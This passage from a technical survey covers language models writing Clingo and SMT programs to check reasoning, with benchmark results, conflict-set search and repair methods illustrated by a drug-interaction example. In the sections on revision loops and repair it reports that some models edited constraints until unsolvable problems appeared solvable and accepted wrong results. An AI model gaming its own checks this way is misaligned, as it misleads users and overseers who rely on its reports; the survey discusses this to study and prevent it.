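SymbolLKG did best on problems made up of explicit constraints and scored lower than Logic-LM on the two benchmarks closest to free-form logic. Fan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to their use of general-purpose categories, since the premises in those benchmarks often end up under a generic heading, while Logic-LM has prompts written for each dataset. The first two columns match the GPT-4 results in the 2023 Logic-LM paper, so the comparison mixes different models as well as different methods.

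The router chose the intended solver for 86.0% of 500 problems. It was right every time on AR-LSAT and LogicalDeduction, but only 53% of the time on ProntoQA. Every problem in a benchmark had the same intended solver, and the router's prompt sends multiple-choice questions to Z3, so part of the score reflects recognizing the format. Fan and colleagues do not report the system's accuracy with a single solver, so it is unclear how much the router helps.

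The choice of solver can also determine how the system treats a missing fact. The router is meant to send questions that allow the answer "unknown" to Prover9 and closed-world questions to Pyke. Fan and colleagues give the example of a text that leaves open whether Jamie won. A language model alone concludes that Jamie did, while SymbolLKG answers "unknown". If Ana's question went to a closed-world engine, the missing interaction would again count as no interaction.

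SymbolLKG also answered an average of 64.2% of questions exactly right across three benchmarks that require combining facts from several documents, compared with 55.0% for HippoRAG 2, the best of the other retrieval systems. A language model wrote these answers from the retrieved material, so the result is evidence for the graph search, not the solvers. SymbolLKG is slow, taking an average of 122 seconds per logic problem, with more than 99% of that time spent on calls to the language model. Building the graph in advance would reduce this time for a fixed collection of documents.

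SymbolLKG extracts its rules automatically, so nobody reviews them before the solver applies them. SOLAR, a system for tax law, has a stage where people could review the rules. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, had language models turn a statute into a fixed vocabulary and a set of rules, and revise them until they gave the right answer for every training case. For each new case, a model only maps the facts onto that vocabulary. Models without built-in step-by-step reasoning calculated 76.4% of tax bills correctly with SOLAR, compared with 18.8% on their own. Reasoning models reached 87.0% without SOLAR, but at a higher cost, so SOLAR's main benefits are that lawyers can inspect the rules and that cheaper models become usable.

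## When the language model writes the rules itself

Hand-written rules cover only the subjects someone wrote them for. A pharmacist's rules about drug interactions can't check an argument about a lease, and nobody can write rules in advance for everything people ask a model. The alternative is to let the model write the whole program, including the rules, for each new problem.

A group at Arizona State University has moved in stages towards having the language model write the rules. In the 2023 system of Yang, Ishay and Lee, GPT-3 only turned sentences into facts, and the researchers wrote the rules for each type of task by hand. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) reports that the module for puzzles about families contained an exhaustive list of family relationships.

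In the same year Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, had GPT-3 and GPT-4 write the rules as well. They used grid puzzles, in which clues such as "Bonita's piece costs $325" determine who made which piece of furniture, from what wood and at what price. The model worked in four steps, each with its own prompt and one or two solved examples:

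1. It put the names and numbers into a form that Clingo accepts.
2. It chose a predicate to connect them, such as `match(E, P, W)` for an employee, a price and a type of wood.
3. It wrote choice rules that allow every possible matching.
4. It turned each clue into a rule that excludes the wrong matchings.

GPT-4's programs solved 92% of 100 test puzzles, while GPT-4 without a solver solved 21%. GPT-4 made eight mistakes, none in syntax, but the system had no way to recover from a mistake. One clue said that the $35,000 structure was 15 square feet smaller than the $29,000 home, and GPT-3 wrote `S1=S2+15` instead of `S1=S2-15`, both of which Clingo accepts.

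### LLM+ASP: write, run, revise

In April 2026 Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, replaced the puzzle-specific prompts with a loop called LLM+ASP, which uses the same prompt for every kind of problem:

1. The model receives the problem and a guide to Clingo's language, and writes a complete program.
2. Clingo runs the program for up to 80 seconds.
3. The model reads the program and Clingo's output. It replies UPDATE and rewrites the program, or replies PASS and accepts the result.
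4. The loop ends when the model accepts a result or has made ten revisions. The model then puts the accepted answer set into words.

In one of their examples, 25 clues describe six houses and the people who live in them. The first program contained this rule, with similar ones for nationalities, house types and so on:

```
{ works_as(H, O) : house(H) } = 1 :- occupation(O).
```

It assigns each occupation to exactly one house, but it doesn't stop a house from getting several occupations or none. In Clingo's answer set, the person in house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect, and house 3 was a loft, a studio, an apartment and a cabin. The model chose UPDATE and added the missing half of the rule:

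```
{ works_as(H, O) : occupation(O) } = 1 :- house(H).
```

The next answer set was correct, and the model accepted it. The first program had run without an error and Clingo had reported it as satisfiable, so the absurd answer was the only sign of the mistake.

### Results on 1,000 problems

Ishay and Lee tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles like the one above, and the researchers added larger ones with up to 12 houses. SudokuBench contains unusual variants of Sudoku, and Mystery Blocksworld contains planning problems in disguised wording. MultiLogicNMR tests default reasoning, with separate questions for skeptical consequences (true in every answer set) and credulous ones (true in at least one). BoardgameQA gives contradictory information and states which rules take priority. The table shows averages over the five models:

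| Test | Problems | Models alone | LLM+ASP, first program only | LLM+ASP with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, hardest puzzles | 100 | 65.3% | 49.8% | 88.5% |
| Larger grid puzzles | 100 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% |
| SudokuBench | 100 | 8.4% | 31.6% | 59.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 | 64.2% | 44.0% | 72.6% |
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | 200 | 59.0% | 80.7% | 90.5% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 200 | 52.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
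| BoardgameQA | 200 | 84.7% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Average | | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement came from revising the programs. On average, the first programs did only slightly better than the models alone, and on three of the seven tests they did worse. The solver helped most where the search was hardest. On puzzles with 12 houses, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none alone and all of them with Clingo, writing about 25,000 tokens per puzzle either way.

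BoardgameQA is the only test with no average gain. Ishay and Lee suggest that models can resolve its conflicts by following a fixed procedure, because the text states the priorities, and that some models may have seen the 2023 questions in training. The four models trained to reason step by step rose from 88.0% to 92.0%, while DeepSeek V3, which has no such training, fell from 71.3% to 44.0%.

DeepSeek V3 was also the weakest model overall:

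| Model | Alone | First program only | With revision | Wrong results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 63.4% | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.3% | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.3% | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% |

A model that reasons well doesn't necessarily write good programs. Without Clingo, o4-mini did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash did better when both models used it. Ishay and Lee think Flash may be better at writing code.

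The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants to rely on such a system. The model is instructed to accept a result only if it is absolutely sure. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 989 of 1,000 results, and 50 of them were wrong. DeepSeek V3 accepted 667, and 249 were wrong. In these cases Clingo had solved the program it received, but the program did not match the problem, and the model that wrote it did not detect the mismatch. A user would see a solver's answer with no sign of the error. Newer models may do better, but the design still relies on the same model to write the program and judge it.

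### What revision repairs

Ishay and Lee also sorted the errors in the final programs. These counts cover the three sets of puzzles and the four reasoning models, which here used a longer guide than in the results above:

| Fault | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not run (syntax) | 360 | 18 |
| It exceeds the time limit | 17 | 9 |
| It has an answer set, but a wrong one | 117 | 127 |
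| It has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Total | 610 | 258 |

The revision loop removed nearly all the syntax errors but barely changed the number of errors of meaning, in which the program ran but described a different puzzle. There were 233 errors of meaning before revision and 231 after it, out of 258 remaining errors. They were not all the same errors, because fixing the syntax of a program that doesn't run can expose a mistake in its meaning.

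The model can compare a wrong answer set with the puzzle, as it did with the lawyer who was also an architect. But if there is no answer set, Clingo reports little more than UNSATISFIABLE. Ishay and Lee suggest extracting the conflicting statements but leave that to future work.

A consistency checker would have to change this loop before using it. Every puzzle has a solution, so UNSATISFIABLE always means the program is wrong. In Ana's case it is the correct result, because the advice to take ibuprofen conflicts with her warfarin. A model that keeps revising until it gets an answer set might drop the interaction or weaken the rule, and the unsafe advice would pass. It would be safer to let the model revise freely only while the program fails to run. Once it runs, any change to the rules should need a reason other than an UNSATISFIABLE result, such as a sentence that the program misrepresents.

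### A short guide works better than a long one

The guide in the prompt made a clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote parts of the official Clingo manual as a guide of about 22,000 tokens, and a second prompt reduced this to 2,600. The averages below cover the puzzles and Mystery Blocksworld. The error counts are for the four reasoning models on the larger grid puzzles:

| Guide | Average accuracy | Errors in operators and list shorthand | Programs with missing constraints |
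|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 84 | 46 |
| Long | 70.0% | 40 | 66 |
| Short | 73.1% | 16 | 32 |

With the long guide, the models wrote better syntax but left out more of the clues. Ishay and Lee call this tendency to miss details in a long prompt "context rot". For a consistency check, a missing constraint is worse than a syntax error. Constraints can only remove answer sets, so leaving one out makes the program more likely to pass the check.

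Part of the gain may come from a complete program in the short guide that solves the ordinary blocks world, a standard exercise in restacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version of that exercise, and accuracy on it rose from 53.2% without a guide to 72.6% with the short one. The guide had no complete solution for the larger grid puzzles, but accuracy on them still rose from 56.2% to 71.3%, so it did help more generally. SudokuBench scores hardly changed.

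The short guide did not help with default reasoning. Skeptical scores fell from 92.9% without it to 90.5% with it, and credulous scores fell from 84.3% to 81.0%. The guide covers choice rules, optimization and planning but has no section on defaults and exceptions, which a checker for medical or legal arguments would need most.

### Answer set programming or classical logic

A system doesn't have to use Clingo. Many use SMT solvers (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), which decide whether a set of statements in classical logic, often with arithmetic, can all be true. Z3, one of the solvers in SymbolLKG, is the best known. Ishay and Lee ran the same loop with an SMT solver in place of Clingo, and gave neither side a guide:

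| Test | With Clingo | With an SMT solver |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, hardest puzzles | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Larger grid puzzles | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| SudokuBench | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| BoardgameQA | 82.1% | 60.1% |

SMT did better than Clingo on both kinds of grid puzzle and on planning. Ishay and Lee attribute this mainly to training data, since Z3 is popular with Python programmers and models were probably trained on far more code for it. With the short guide, Clingo overtook SMT on ZebraLogic and Mystery Blocksworld and nearly caught up on the larger puzzles, but the models were given no guide for SMT.

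On default reasoning, SMT scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The systems answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the skeptical questions, although that was the right answer to only a third of them. This happened because SMT uses classical logic, which has no default negation. If the records contain nothing about contraindications, Clingo concludes that Ana may take ibuprofen. Classical logic leaves open whether the drug is contraindicated, so the permission does not follow.

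A programmer can get the same effect in SMT by stating that a drug is contraindicated *only* if it interacts with something the patient takes, and that the lists of drugs and interactions are complete. The programmer has to rewrite these statements whenever a rule gains an exception, and the models rarely produced them unprompted. MultiLogicNMR also defines its correct answers in terms that ASP implements directly, so it was likely to favor Clingo. "Unknown" is sometimes the better answer, for example when nobody has checked whether two drugs interact.

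On problems that don't need defaults, language models can do worse with ASP than with other formal languages. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate the same reasoning problems into four formal languages, with one example in the prompt and no chance to revise. Average scores over two benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, were 65.3% for first-order logic in its usual notation, 60.4% for first-order logic in the notation of NLTK (a Python library), 53.9% for ASP, and 45.8% for Pyke.

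The ranking of the formal languages depended heavily on the model. Llama 8B scored 6.8% with ASP and 52.0% with first-order logic. DeepSeek R1, a large model trained for long reasoning, did best with ASP when it was allowed 20,480 tokens, at 88.8% against 85.5%. Beiser and colleagues consider such small differences inconclusive, though. ASP programs usually ran, so ASP lost more points to wrong answers than to syntax errors.

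Together, the two studies favor ASP for rules with exceptions, if a capable model writes the program. First-order logic or SMT may well be better for arguments without exceptions, or when a small model writes the program.

### What "not" means in Clingo

The choice of language also matters because a translator can misinterpret it. Chen's LLM-SS answers yes-or-no questions on any subject, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. Llama 2 7B writes the relevant premises, a second small model translates them into a Clingo program, and Clingo derives the answer. A grammar keeps the program within Clingo's syntax.

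On StrategyQA, a benchmark of such questions, the grammar reduced the share of unanswered questions from 17.8% to 1.5% and raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. That is not much better than guessing, and below the 60.6% that Llama 2 scored with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Chen blames the translation, since Clingo makes no mistakes and both methods gather facts in much the same way. In some programs, one premise contained "1519" and another "16th century", which Clingo cannot compare. The models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

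Chen's reason for choosing Clingo over Prolog is mistaken, however. According to the paper, `not P` in Clingo means that P is false, whereas Prolog's negation means only that P cannot be proven. A program of one line is enough to test this:

```
safe(ibuprofen) :- not harmful(ibuprofen).
```

Clingo returns an answer set that contains `safe(ibuprofen)`, although nothing in the program establishes that ibuprofen is harmless. `not` therefore means that the program cannot derive `harmful(ibuprofen)`, rather than that `harmful(ibuprofen)` is false. Ishay and Lee read it this way, and *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto Santana, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "negation as failure", also the usual name for Prolog's negation.

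The mistake could be harmful in a checker. A translator who shares Chen's reading might write `not allergic(P, penicillin)` to require a negative allergy test, but that requirement needs strong negation. The program would then approve every patient whose allergies nobody had recorded. Chen does not report whether the misunderstanding affected any test questions.

### Rules that outlast a single problem

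LLM+ASP writes new rules for every problem, so nobody has time to review them. Another option, which SOLAR uses for tax law, is to have a model write one set of rules for a whole subject, test it on known cases and reuse it. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) tried this in July 2026 with questions about images and videos. Each model started with an empty file and had an hour, 100 solved examples and access to Clingo. The images, videos and questions were already written as facts, so the models only had to write the rules.

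Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all reached 100% on new questions about simple computer-generated scenes. On photographs they scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, compared with 77.5% for a rule set written by people. On videos they scored between 92.7% and 95.3%. Most of the five smaller models did badly, and gpt-oss-120b never produced a usable rule set.

More revision does not always help. On the photographs, GPT-5 scored 41.8% with the full hour and 50.2% when it wrote its rules in a single attempt. Its rules gave no answer to most of the questions.

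An expert could review such rules before a consistency checker used them, but that may be a lot of reading. For the photographs, Opus wrote an average of 343 rules, compared with 57 in the version written by a person. The method also needs solved examples, and few organizations have a collection of arguments marked as consistent or inconsistent.

Borroto Santana and colleagues use examples more directly. In their system, LLM2LAS, Llama 3.3 70B translates short stories and questions into facts, and a program called ILASP searches for rules that give the right answers and exclude the wrong ones. It can learn from stories about people moving around, for example, that a person who goes to the bedroom is no longer in the kitchen. The system learned rules with perfect accuracy for 15 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a benchmark of very simple stories. It solved two more after the researchers helped by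 hand, in one case by adding a rule for counting. For the other three, ILASP had too many possible rules to search, even though the stories have a tiny vocabulary. The search would be much larger for real contracts or medical guidelines.

*Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (Hite, Saud and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the language model, GPT-4o, to simplifying a puzzle's sentences and listing the people and things in it. A parser then turns each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who does what to whom. An ordinary program converts the graphs into constraints using fixed rules, so the same graph always produces the same constraint.

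The system solved both puzzles that Hite and colleagues present, but one needed a correction by hand. The parser had dropped the negation from "Johan is not last in line", so the constraint required Johan to be last. Hite and colleagues call such errors relatively rare because only one line of the puzzle was affected, but a single missing negation can reverse the result of a consistency check.

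## Testing a conclusion and locating the contradiction

Once the facts and rules are in the program, the system must add the conclusion to be tested. Adding it in the obvious way makes the check useless.

### Three ways to add a conclusion

Ana's program has four facts and two rules, and its only answer set contains `contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen)`. Suppose the system adds the model's conclusion as a fifth fact:

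```
may_take(ana, ibuprofen).
```

Clingo returns SATISFIABLE, with an answer set in which ibuprofen is contraindicated for Ana and she may take it. A pharmacist would call that a contradiction, but nothing in the program forbids the two atoms from appearing together. The rule for `may_take` is only one way to derive a permission. Here the permission is stated as a fact, so it holds whether or not the rule applies.

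The system can instead require the conclusion with a constraint:

```
:- not may_take(ana, ibuprofen).
```

The constraint rejects every answer set in which the permission is missing. A constraint cannot support an atom, so the rules must still derive the permission. The interaction blocks that derivation, so the program has no answer set.

The remaining option is to keep the conclusion as a fact and state what it is incompatible with:

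```
may_take(ana, ibuprofen).
:- may_take(P, D), contraindicated(P, D).
```

This program has no answer set either, but the test is weaker because it also rejects conclusions that are merely unsupported. Suppose the model recommends paracetamol and the graph doesn't record what paracetamol treats. The program cannot derive that paracetamol is permitted, so the conclusion fails when it is required. It passes when added as a fact, because nothing contradicts it. Requiring support makes sense for a medical permission, but it would be too strict for a passing remark outside the graph's intended scope, such as that Ana dislikes tablets.

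Adding the conclusion as a fact can also trigger other rules. If a rule schedules a follow-up call for anyone who may take ibuprofen, adding the untested conclusion that Ana may take it would result in a call being scheduled for her. A constraint only removes answer sets, so it can't trigger other rules.

### The possible verdicts

For a conclusion c, the constraint `:- not c.` keeps the answer sets that contain c, and `:- c.` keeps the ones that lack it. A checker can run the program once with each constraint and once with neither:

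| Program alone | With `:- not c.` | With `:- c.` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | c holds in every answer set |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | satisfiable | c holds in some |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | c holds in none |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | no verdict, because the premises conflict |

Ana's ibuprofen holds in no answer set. A cautious checker would pass only conclusions that hold in every answer set.

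A conclusion that holds in none of the answer sets may contradict the program or merely lack support from it. Adding the conclusion as a fact, together with the constraint on incompatible atoms, shows which is the case. The conclusion about ibuprofen still fails, so it contradicts the program, while the one about paracetamol passes and is only unsupported.

The checker must first run the program without the conclusion, because any conclusion follows trivially from a program with no answer set. In the earlier program, for example, the hospital lists warfarin among Ana's drugs and her doctor denies it, so there is no answer set. If the checker ran only the test with `:- c.`, it would find no answer set without the permission and report that ibuprofen is safe. If it ran only the test with `:- not c.`, it would wrongly attribute the contradiction between the two records to the model.

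*VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a system that runs this first check with the IDP-Z3 solver. If the knowledge base is inconsistent, the system treats this as a translation error and has the language model translate the text again. Like LLM+ASP's revision loop, this approach suits puzzles better than medical records, which can contradict one another even when translated perfectly.

### Why deleting facts one by one goes wrong

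When the solver returns UNSATISFIABLE, the system still needs a conflict set to identify which statements clash. A conflict set is a group of statements that cannot all hold under the given rules, but can if any one of them is removed. A program may have several conflict sets of different sizes.

The natural way to locate the contradiction is to delete one statement at a time and run the solver again. If there is still no answer set, the contradiction didn't depend on the deleted statement, so that statement stays out. Otherwise, the statement goes back in. This works in classical logic, where removing a statement can never create a contradiction.

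The search fails on Ana's program with the required conclusion. Deleting `has(ana, headache)` leaves the permission without support, so the program still has no answer set and the search does not restore the fact. The same then happens with the other three facts. The search ends with a program that has no facts but is still unsatisfiable, and it never identifies warfarin as part of the problem.

The cause is nonmonotonicity. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider give a minimal example in *Inconsistent Cores for ASP*. The constraint `:- not a.` is inconsistent on its own, but adding the fact `a.` makes the program consistent. They prove that this makes some searches harder. Deciding whether a program has an inconsistent subset of rules is coNP-complete without default negation, but one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy with it.

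### Switching facts and assuming them true

The solution is to make each fact optional with a choice rule:

```
{ has(ana, headache); treats(ibuprofen, headache);
  takes(ana, warfarin); interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen) }.
```

With its two rules unchanged, the program now has 16 answer sets, one for each combination of the four facts. The system then runs Clingo with assumptions, which are atoms that must be true in that run. As *Cautious Reasoning in ASP via Minimal Models and Unsatisfiable Cores* explains, assuming an atom works like adding a constraint that requires it. If the system assumes all four facts, one answer set remains, and that set does not contain `may_take(ana, ibuprofen)`. If the system also assumes that atom, no answer set remains.

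Dropping an assumption is different from deleting a fact. If the system stops assuming that Ana has a headache, the solver may still include the headache, so the permission doesn't lose its support. For a program P and a set of assumptions A, let S(P, A) be the answer sets of P that contain every atom in A. Then

$$A' \subseteq A \;\Rightarrow\; S(P, A) \subseteq S(P, A')$$

Removing assumptions can therefore never eliminate an answer set. If a group of assumptions conflicts, every larger group that contains it also conflicts, so the deletion method works again. The rules are still nonmonotonic, but the search never removes anything from the program.

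In Ana's case the search starts from five assumptions and tries to drop each in turn:

| Assumption dropped | Result | Part of the conflict set? |
|---|---|---|
| `has(ana, headache)` | no answer set | no |
| `treats(ibuprofen, headache)` | no answer set | no |
| `takes(ana, warfarin)` | an answer set in which Ana takes no warfarin | yes |
| `interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen)` | an answer set without the interaction | yes |
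| `may_take(ana, ibuprofen)` | an answer set in which ibuprofen is contraindicated | yes |

The conflict set contains the facts about warfarin and the interaction, along with the model's conclusion. If the graph had no record of what ibuprofen treats, the conflict set would contain only the conclusion. This would mean that the conclusion lacks support, and the system should look for missing facts before it reports a contradiction.

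The two rules cannot appear in the conflict set because they are not optional. That is appropriate if a pharmacist has reviewed them. If a language model wrote them, the system can give each rule a switch:

```
{ use(r1) }.
contraindicated(P, D) :- takes(P, E), interacts(E, D), use(r1).
```

With `use(r1)` among the assumptions, the conflict set gains a fourth member, and the rule comes under suspicion too.

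Existing tools can help locate a contradiction. According to Potassco, Clingo can return the subset of assumptions that made a run unsatisfiable. That subset may include unnecessary members, so it usually needs shrinking. Clingexplaid, the command-line program in *Tools to aid the development of explanation systems using clingo*, turns facts into choices and assumptions automatically. Its example program contains the facts `a(1..5).` and `b(5..10).` and a constraint that no number can be in both groups. Clingexplaid returns `a(5)` and `b(5)` from these 11 facts. Clinguin's *ExplanationBackend* uses the same method to color the clashing digits of a Sudoku red.

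Deletion takes one solver run per assumption, which is slow if the program has 1,000 facts. Binary search is faster when the conflict set is small. It puts the assumptions in a fixed order and finds the shortest prefix that conflicts by repeatedly halving the range. The last assumption in that prefix must belong to a conflict set. The search keeps it, looks for the next member among the assumptions before it, and stops when the kept assumptions conflict by themselves. With 1,000 assumptions, each member takes about ten runs, so a conflict set of three takes 30 or 40. Kostka and Chudziak's belief-checking agents use a binary search of this kind.

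### Returning the conflict to the model

The system then puts the conflict set into words. Fixed templates are safer for this than a language model, since the language model in LLMASP added a claim when it summarized the solver's results. For Ana, the message could be that the hospital recorded warfarin on 10 January 2026, that the drug database lists an interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, and that these two facts rule out the conclusion that she may take ibuprofen.

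The model can withdraw the conclusion, revise it by suggesting another drug, or dispute a premise. A dispute may be justified, for example if Ana has just written that she stopped taking warfarin. But the system should check the record before accepting a dispute, because deleting any member of the conflict set restores consistency, and dangerous advice would pass the consistency check if the model deleted the fact that Ana takes warfarin.

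A system can prevent this by letting the model change only its own statements. In the terms of *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), the retrieved facts are "hard", the model's statements are "soft", and repairs can change only the soft ones. The paper also explains why one repair may not be enough. A repair must remove at least one member of every conflict set, but a single search finds only one such set. Suppose Ana also takes aspirin, which interacts with ibuprofen too. Deleting the warfarin premise leaves the aspirin conflict, while withdrawing the conclusion resolves both. The system therefore has to rerun the whole check after each repair.

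Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested what a conflict set adds to the feedback. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2, translated 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems into Clingo programs. If a program had no answer set, the model received either the solver's bare message or a conflict set of the program's constraints, and had up to three attempts to repair the program. Sarkar could delete constraints without using switches because removing a constraint never removes an answer set.

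After receiving the conflict set, the model could correct a constraint that misstated the problem. If all the constraints stated the problem correctly, it could leave the program unchanged, and the system would report that the problem had no solution. In one example, the conflict set contained seven constraints from a work roster: the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each of the six workers. The model identified its staffing requirement as too strict, and its next program produced a valid roster.

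Fourteen of the problems had no solution. When the weaker model received only the bare message, it invented solutions to 11 of them (79%), presumably by editing constraints until something passed. With the conflict set, it invented a solution to only one (7%). The stronger model never invented a solution with either kind of feedback, and the conflict set raised its overall accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%, a difference of one problem. Its accuracy was higher, at 98.7%, when it reasoned step by step without Clingo. The evidence for conflict sets therefore comes from a weak model and a small number of problems, but the failure they reduced is the one that would let Ana's ibuprofen pass the check.

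Sarkar believed that nobody had used minimal conflicts as feedback on a language model's translation before, but *VERUS-LM* had described this in January 2025.

Repair can make answers agree without making them much more accurate. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 short case files, each with several related questions. After each answer, a solver tested whether all the model's statements so far could be true together. If not, the model received the conflicting statements and could change its latest answer, weaken it or retract an earlier one. The share of case files whose answers were all compatible rose from 56% to 94%. The checks accounted for most of this rise, and repair typically added 5 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy on individual questions changed little and was sometimes slightly lower than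 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

One possible reason is that their system chooses repairs that retract as few earlier answers as possible. If the model makes a mistake early on and then gives a correct answer that conflicts with it, the system will tend to change the correct one.

*VeriCoT* (2025) reports a more useful measure, the share of answers that pass the check and are correct. Its system translates a model's reasoning into logic and returns the failed steps with the premises and error messages. One round of self-correction raised that share by an average of 9.5 percentage points, a relative gain of about 41%.

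An earlier loop of this type used an ontology instead of a logic program. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti built a small ontology of engines and their parts in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (April 2025). It records, for example, that pistons belong to oil engines and batteries to electric ones. A simple classifier matches each sentence to one of a fixed list of logical statements, and a reasoner called HermiT tests whether that statement is consistent with the ontology. If it isn't, the system turns HermiT's explanation into a new prompt.

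The researchers report results for four sentences. HermiT accepted that a piston can cause an oil engine to fail and that a motor can cause an electric engine to fail. It rejected the claims that a battery causes an oil engine to fail and that a battery does not cause an electric engine to fail. All four verdicts were correct. The experiment shows that the parts of the loop work together, but the researchers simulated the model's corrected replies by hand, so it provides no evidence for the "significant improvements" in accuracy that the abstract mentions.

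### Ranking repairs by cost

A system can also have Clingo choose the repair. A weak constraint, written `:~`, permits a violation but charges for it, and Clingo looks for the answer set with the lowest total cost. Here Ana's headache and its treatment are ordinary facts, the two rules stay as they were, and `claim` stands for the model's conclusion:

```
{ takes(ana, warfarin); interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen); claim }.
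:- claim, not may_take(ana, ibuprofen).

:~ not claim.                            [1, claim]
:~ not takes(ana, warfarin).             [5, takes]
:~ not interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen).   [9, interacts]
```

The penalty is 1 for giving up the claim, 5 for the warfarin record, and 9 for the interaction, so Clingo drops the claim. The names after the numbers are needed because Clingo would otherwise count two violations with the same penalty only once.

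The quality of the result depends on the weights. If the claim had a weight of 10, Clingo would delete the warfarin record. Weights also add up, so Clingo would delete a record with a weight of 5 to keep six claims with a weight of 1 each. Priority levels prevent this. Writing `[1@2, takes]` puts the record on level 2, and Clingo deletes a level 2 statement only if deleting statements on lower levels can't resolve the contradiction.

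Sometimes the right repair is to add a fact rather than delete one. Janota and Marques-Silva (2014), in *On Minimal Corrections in ASP*, point out that adding a fact can make an inconsistent answer set program consistent, which never happens in classical logic. In the version of Ana's program with dated records, adding a note that she stopped taking warfarin in November resolves the conflict and leaves the January record intact. A system that only deletes facts would never suggest looking for such a note. One could add a practically unlimited number of facts, so Janota and Marques-Silva have the user list the candidates in advance. They also leave the final choice of what to correct to a person.

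### Reasoning with the contradiction left in

Some systems keep contradictory statements instead of repairing them. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use such a logic in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, first published in 2025 and extended in 2026. For each basic statement, their system separately asks a language model whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it.

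| Verified? | Refuted? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | a glut: conflicting evidence |
| no | no | a gap: no evidence |

The system gives a verdict only in the first two cases. On 400 question-and-answer pairs from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, three large models from 2024 and 2025 averaged an F1 score of 0.74 this way, compared with 0.66 when they had to answer true or false. But they gave a verdict on only 58% of the pairs, so part of the improvement probably comes from skipping the hard ones. Asking both questions also took more than twice as long.

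Allen and colleagues also tried the method on drug safety. They wrote 28 rules, some deliberately false, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive, and 200 facts about particular drugs. The system derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 gluts, including all 25 statements, derived from the false rules, that an opioid is non-addictive. It found two gaps, one on whether aspirin is safe for the heart, where the medical evidence is mixed. The run took nearly 13 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o's responses.

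Here the language model checks the database, the reverse of Ana's case. This can expose a false rule that contradicts nothing else in the program, which Clingo cannot do. However, the researchers planted the errors themselves and chose well-known ones, so the result is weak evidence of how many subtle errors the method would find or how often it would flag a correct rule.

A Clingo program can tolerate contradictions in a similar way if it stores evidence for and against a statement under separate predicates. The hospital's entry and the doctor's denial could become:

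```
listed(ana, warfarin).
denied(ana, warfarin).

disputed(P, D) :- listed(P, D), denied(P, D).
takes(P, D) :- listed(P, D).
```

The program still has an answer set. It marks the warfarin as disputed and treats it as taken until someone resolves the dispute. Ibuprofen stays blocked, and the program can still answer questions about paracetamol.

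## Checking arguments that contain objections and unstated premises

The checks so far treat an argument as a list of facts and a conclusion. Real arguments also contain objections, replies and exceptions, and people leave out premises they expect the reader to supply. Suppose a conversation about Ana contains three statements:

1. Ana may take ibuprofen for her headache.
2. Ibuprofen interacts with the warfarin she takes.
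3. She stopped taking warfarin last month.

A faithful translation that loads all three statements as facts produces a contradiction, because the second assumes that Ana takes warfarin and the third denies it. The conversation still makes sense, because the second statement is an objection to the first and the third is a reply to that objection. A program can evaluate the exchange only if it has information about which statement counts against which.

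### Dung's argumentation framework

Phan Minh Dung introduced a simple model of arguments and objections in 1995. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of arguments A with an attack relation, which is a list of pairs (a, b) where a attacks b. The model does not represent what the arguments are about.

A stable extension is a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. One equation covers both conditions:

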